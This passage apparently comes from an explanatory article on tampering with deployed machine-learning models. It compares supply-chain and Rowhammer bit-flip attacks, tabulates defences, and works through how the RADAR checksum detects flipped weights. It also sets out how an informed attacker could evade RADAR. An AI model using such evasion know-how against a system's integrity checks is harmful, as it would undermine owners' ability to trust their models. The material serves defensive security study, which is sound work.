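PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of a MITRE ATLAS entry about Trend Micro's work, reports that about 70% of the exposed registries allowed this. But it counts more than 8,000 registries, while Trend Micro's survey has 3,579, so it is unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. Even if the true figure were much lower, open registries would be a more practical route than Rowhammer, which requires the attacker to run a program on the right machine and requires that machine to have vulnerable memory.

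The entry classes the case as an exercise. There seems to be no publicly documented real incident in which an attacker probed a deployed model and used its answers to choose a change to it. The attackers in the tampering research described above didn't do this either. They read the weights, recovered them through side channels, or made changes that didn't depend on the weights.

### Defences for each target

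| Target | Suitable defences | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision code | Restrict who can change it, require a second person's approval, sign the released code | Someone with approval rights may cooperate with the attacker |
| Model file | Separate permission to read from permission to write, sign the file | An attacker may alter the model before the owner signs it |
| Weights in memory | Error correction, regular checks of the weights while the model runs | Some combinations of flips may escape the checks |
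| Software that runs the model | Sign the software, limit the privileges of other programs | Malware with full control may turn off the checks |

To sign a model file, the owner computes a short code from its contents and encrypts the code with a secret key. The server repeats the computation before it loads the file and refuses to run a model whose code doesn't match. Even changing "meeting" from −2 to −3 alters the code, so the server detects small edits as reliably as a replacement of the whole file.

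Signing doesn't help the customer in the study by Liao and colleagues, because the attacker controls the server that produces the model. The customer could test the finished model on emails it had kept back. The test set in the study had more than 6,600 emails, so a loss of 0.68 percentage points means about 45 extra mistakes. But the customer has never seen the original model, so it can't tell how many mistakes that model would have made.

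Checking the file's signature at load time also misses bit flips that happen afterwards. The file on disk stays correct, and restarting the model from it removes the evidence. Detecting such flips requires checking the weights in memory.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, describe a check that runs whenever the processor fetches weights from memory. It divides the weights in each layer into groups and adds up each group to get a sum $M$. It then calculates a two-bit signature,

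$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2 \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

and compares it with the correct signature, which is stored on the processor chip, out of Rowhammer's reach. Flipping a weight's first bit changes $M$ by 128, which always changes $S_B$.

| Weights in the group | Sum $M$ | Signature ($S_A$, $S_B$) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, −5, 40, 10 | 65 | 0, 0 | Correct |
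| −108, −5, 40, 10 | −63 | 1, 1 | Flip detected |
| −108, 123, 40, 10 | 65 | 0, 0 | Two flips missed |

The two flips in the last row cancel out. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them. If it reverses the second weight, the correct sum is 75 and the sum after both flips is −181. The signature changes from 0, 0 to 1, 0, so RADAR detects the attack. It also forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so an attacker can't easily tell which ones are checked together.

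On average, RADAR detected more than 95% of the bit flips that a gradient-based attack made in ResNet-18, another relative of ResNet-50, and it added less than 2% to the running time. When RADAR detects a flip, it sets the whole group of weights that contains it to zero. Ten flips had reduced the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 70% to 0.2%, and this repair raised it to between 61% and 66%, depending on the size of the groups.

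Li and colleagues didn't test RADAR against B3FA. RADAR should detect the flips, since B3FA always changes the first bit, but its repair, which sets the whole group of weights to zero, would probably work badly. Gradient-based attacks mostly turn small weights into large ones, so zero is close to the original value, but B3FA turns large weights into small ones. Setting those to zero would leave the damage in place and erase the rest of the group. The owner would do better to reload the model from a clean file.

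Checking only the most sensitive parts of a model is less reliable. Ghavami and colleagues point out that Hashtag, which protects the layers most vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, may leave out the layers B3FA chooses. When Yao and colleagues simulated protecting the bits that were most damaging to flip, the attack found others that worked about as well, even after ten rounds of protection.

An attacker who knows about RADAR can flip the second bit of each weight instead of the first. Doing similar damage to ResNet-20 then takes about 30 flips instead of 10, and Li and colleagues say that a third signature bit would detect these flips. RADAR also assumes that the attacker can't take over the operating system. Attacks like GPUBreach end with full control of the computer, which would let the attacker switch the check off.
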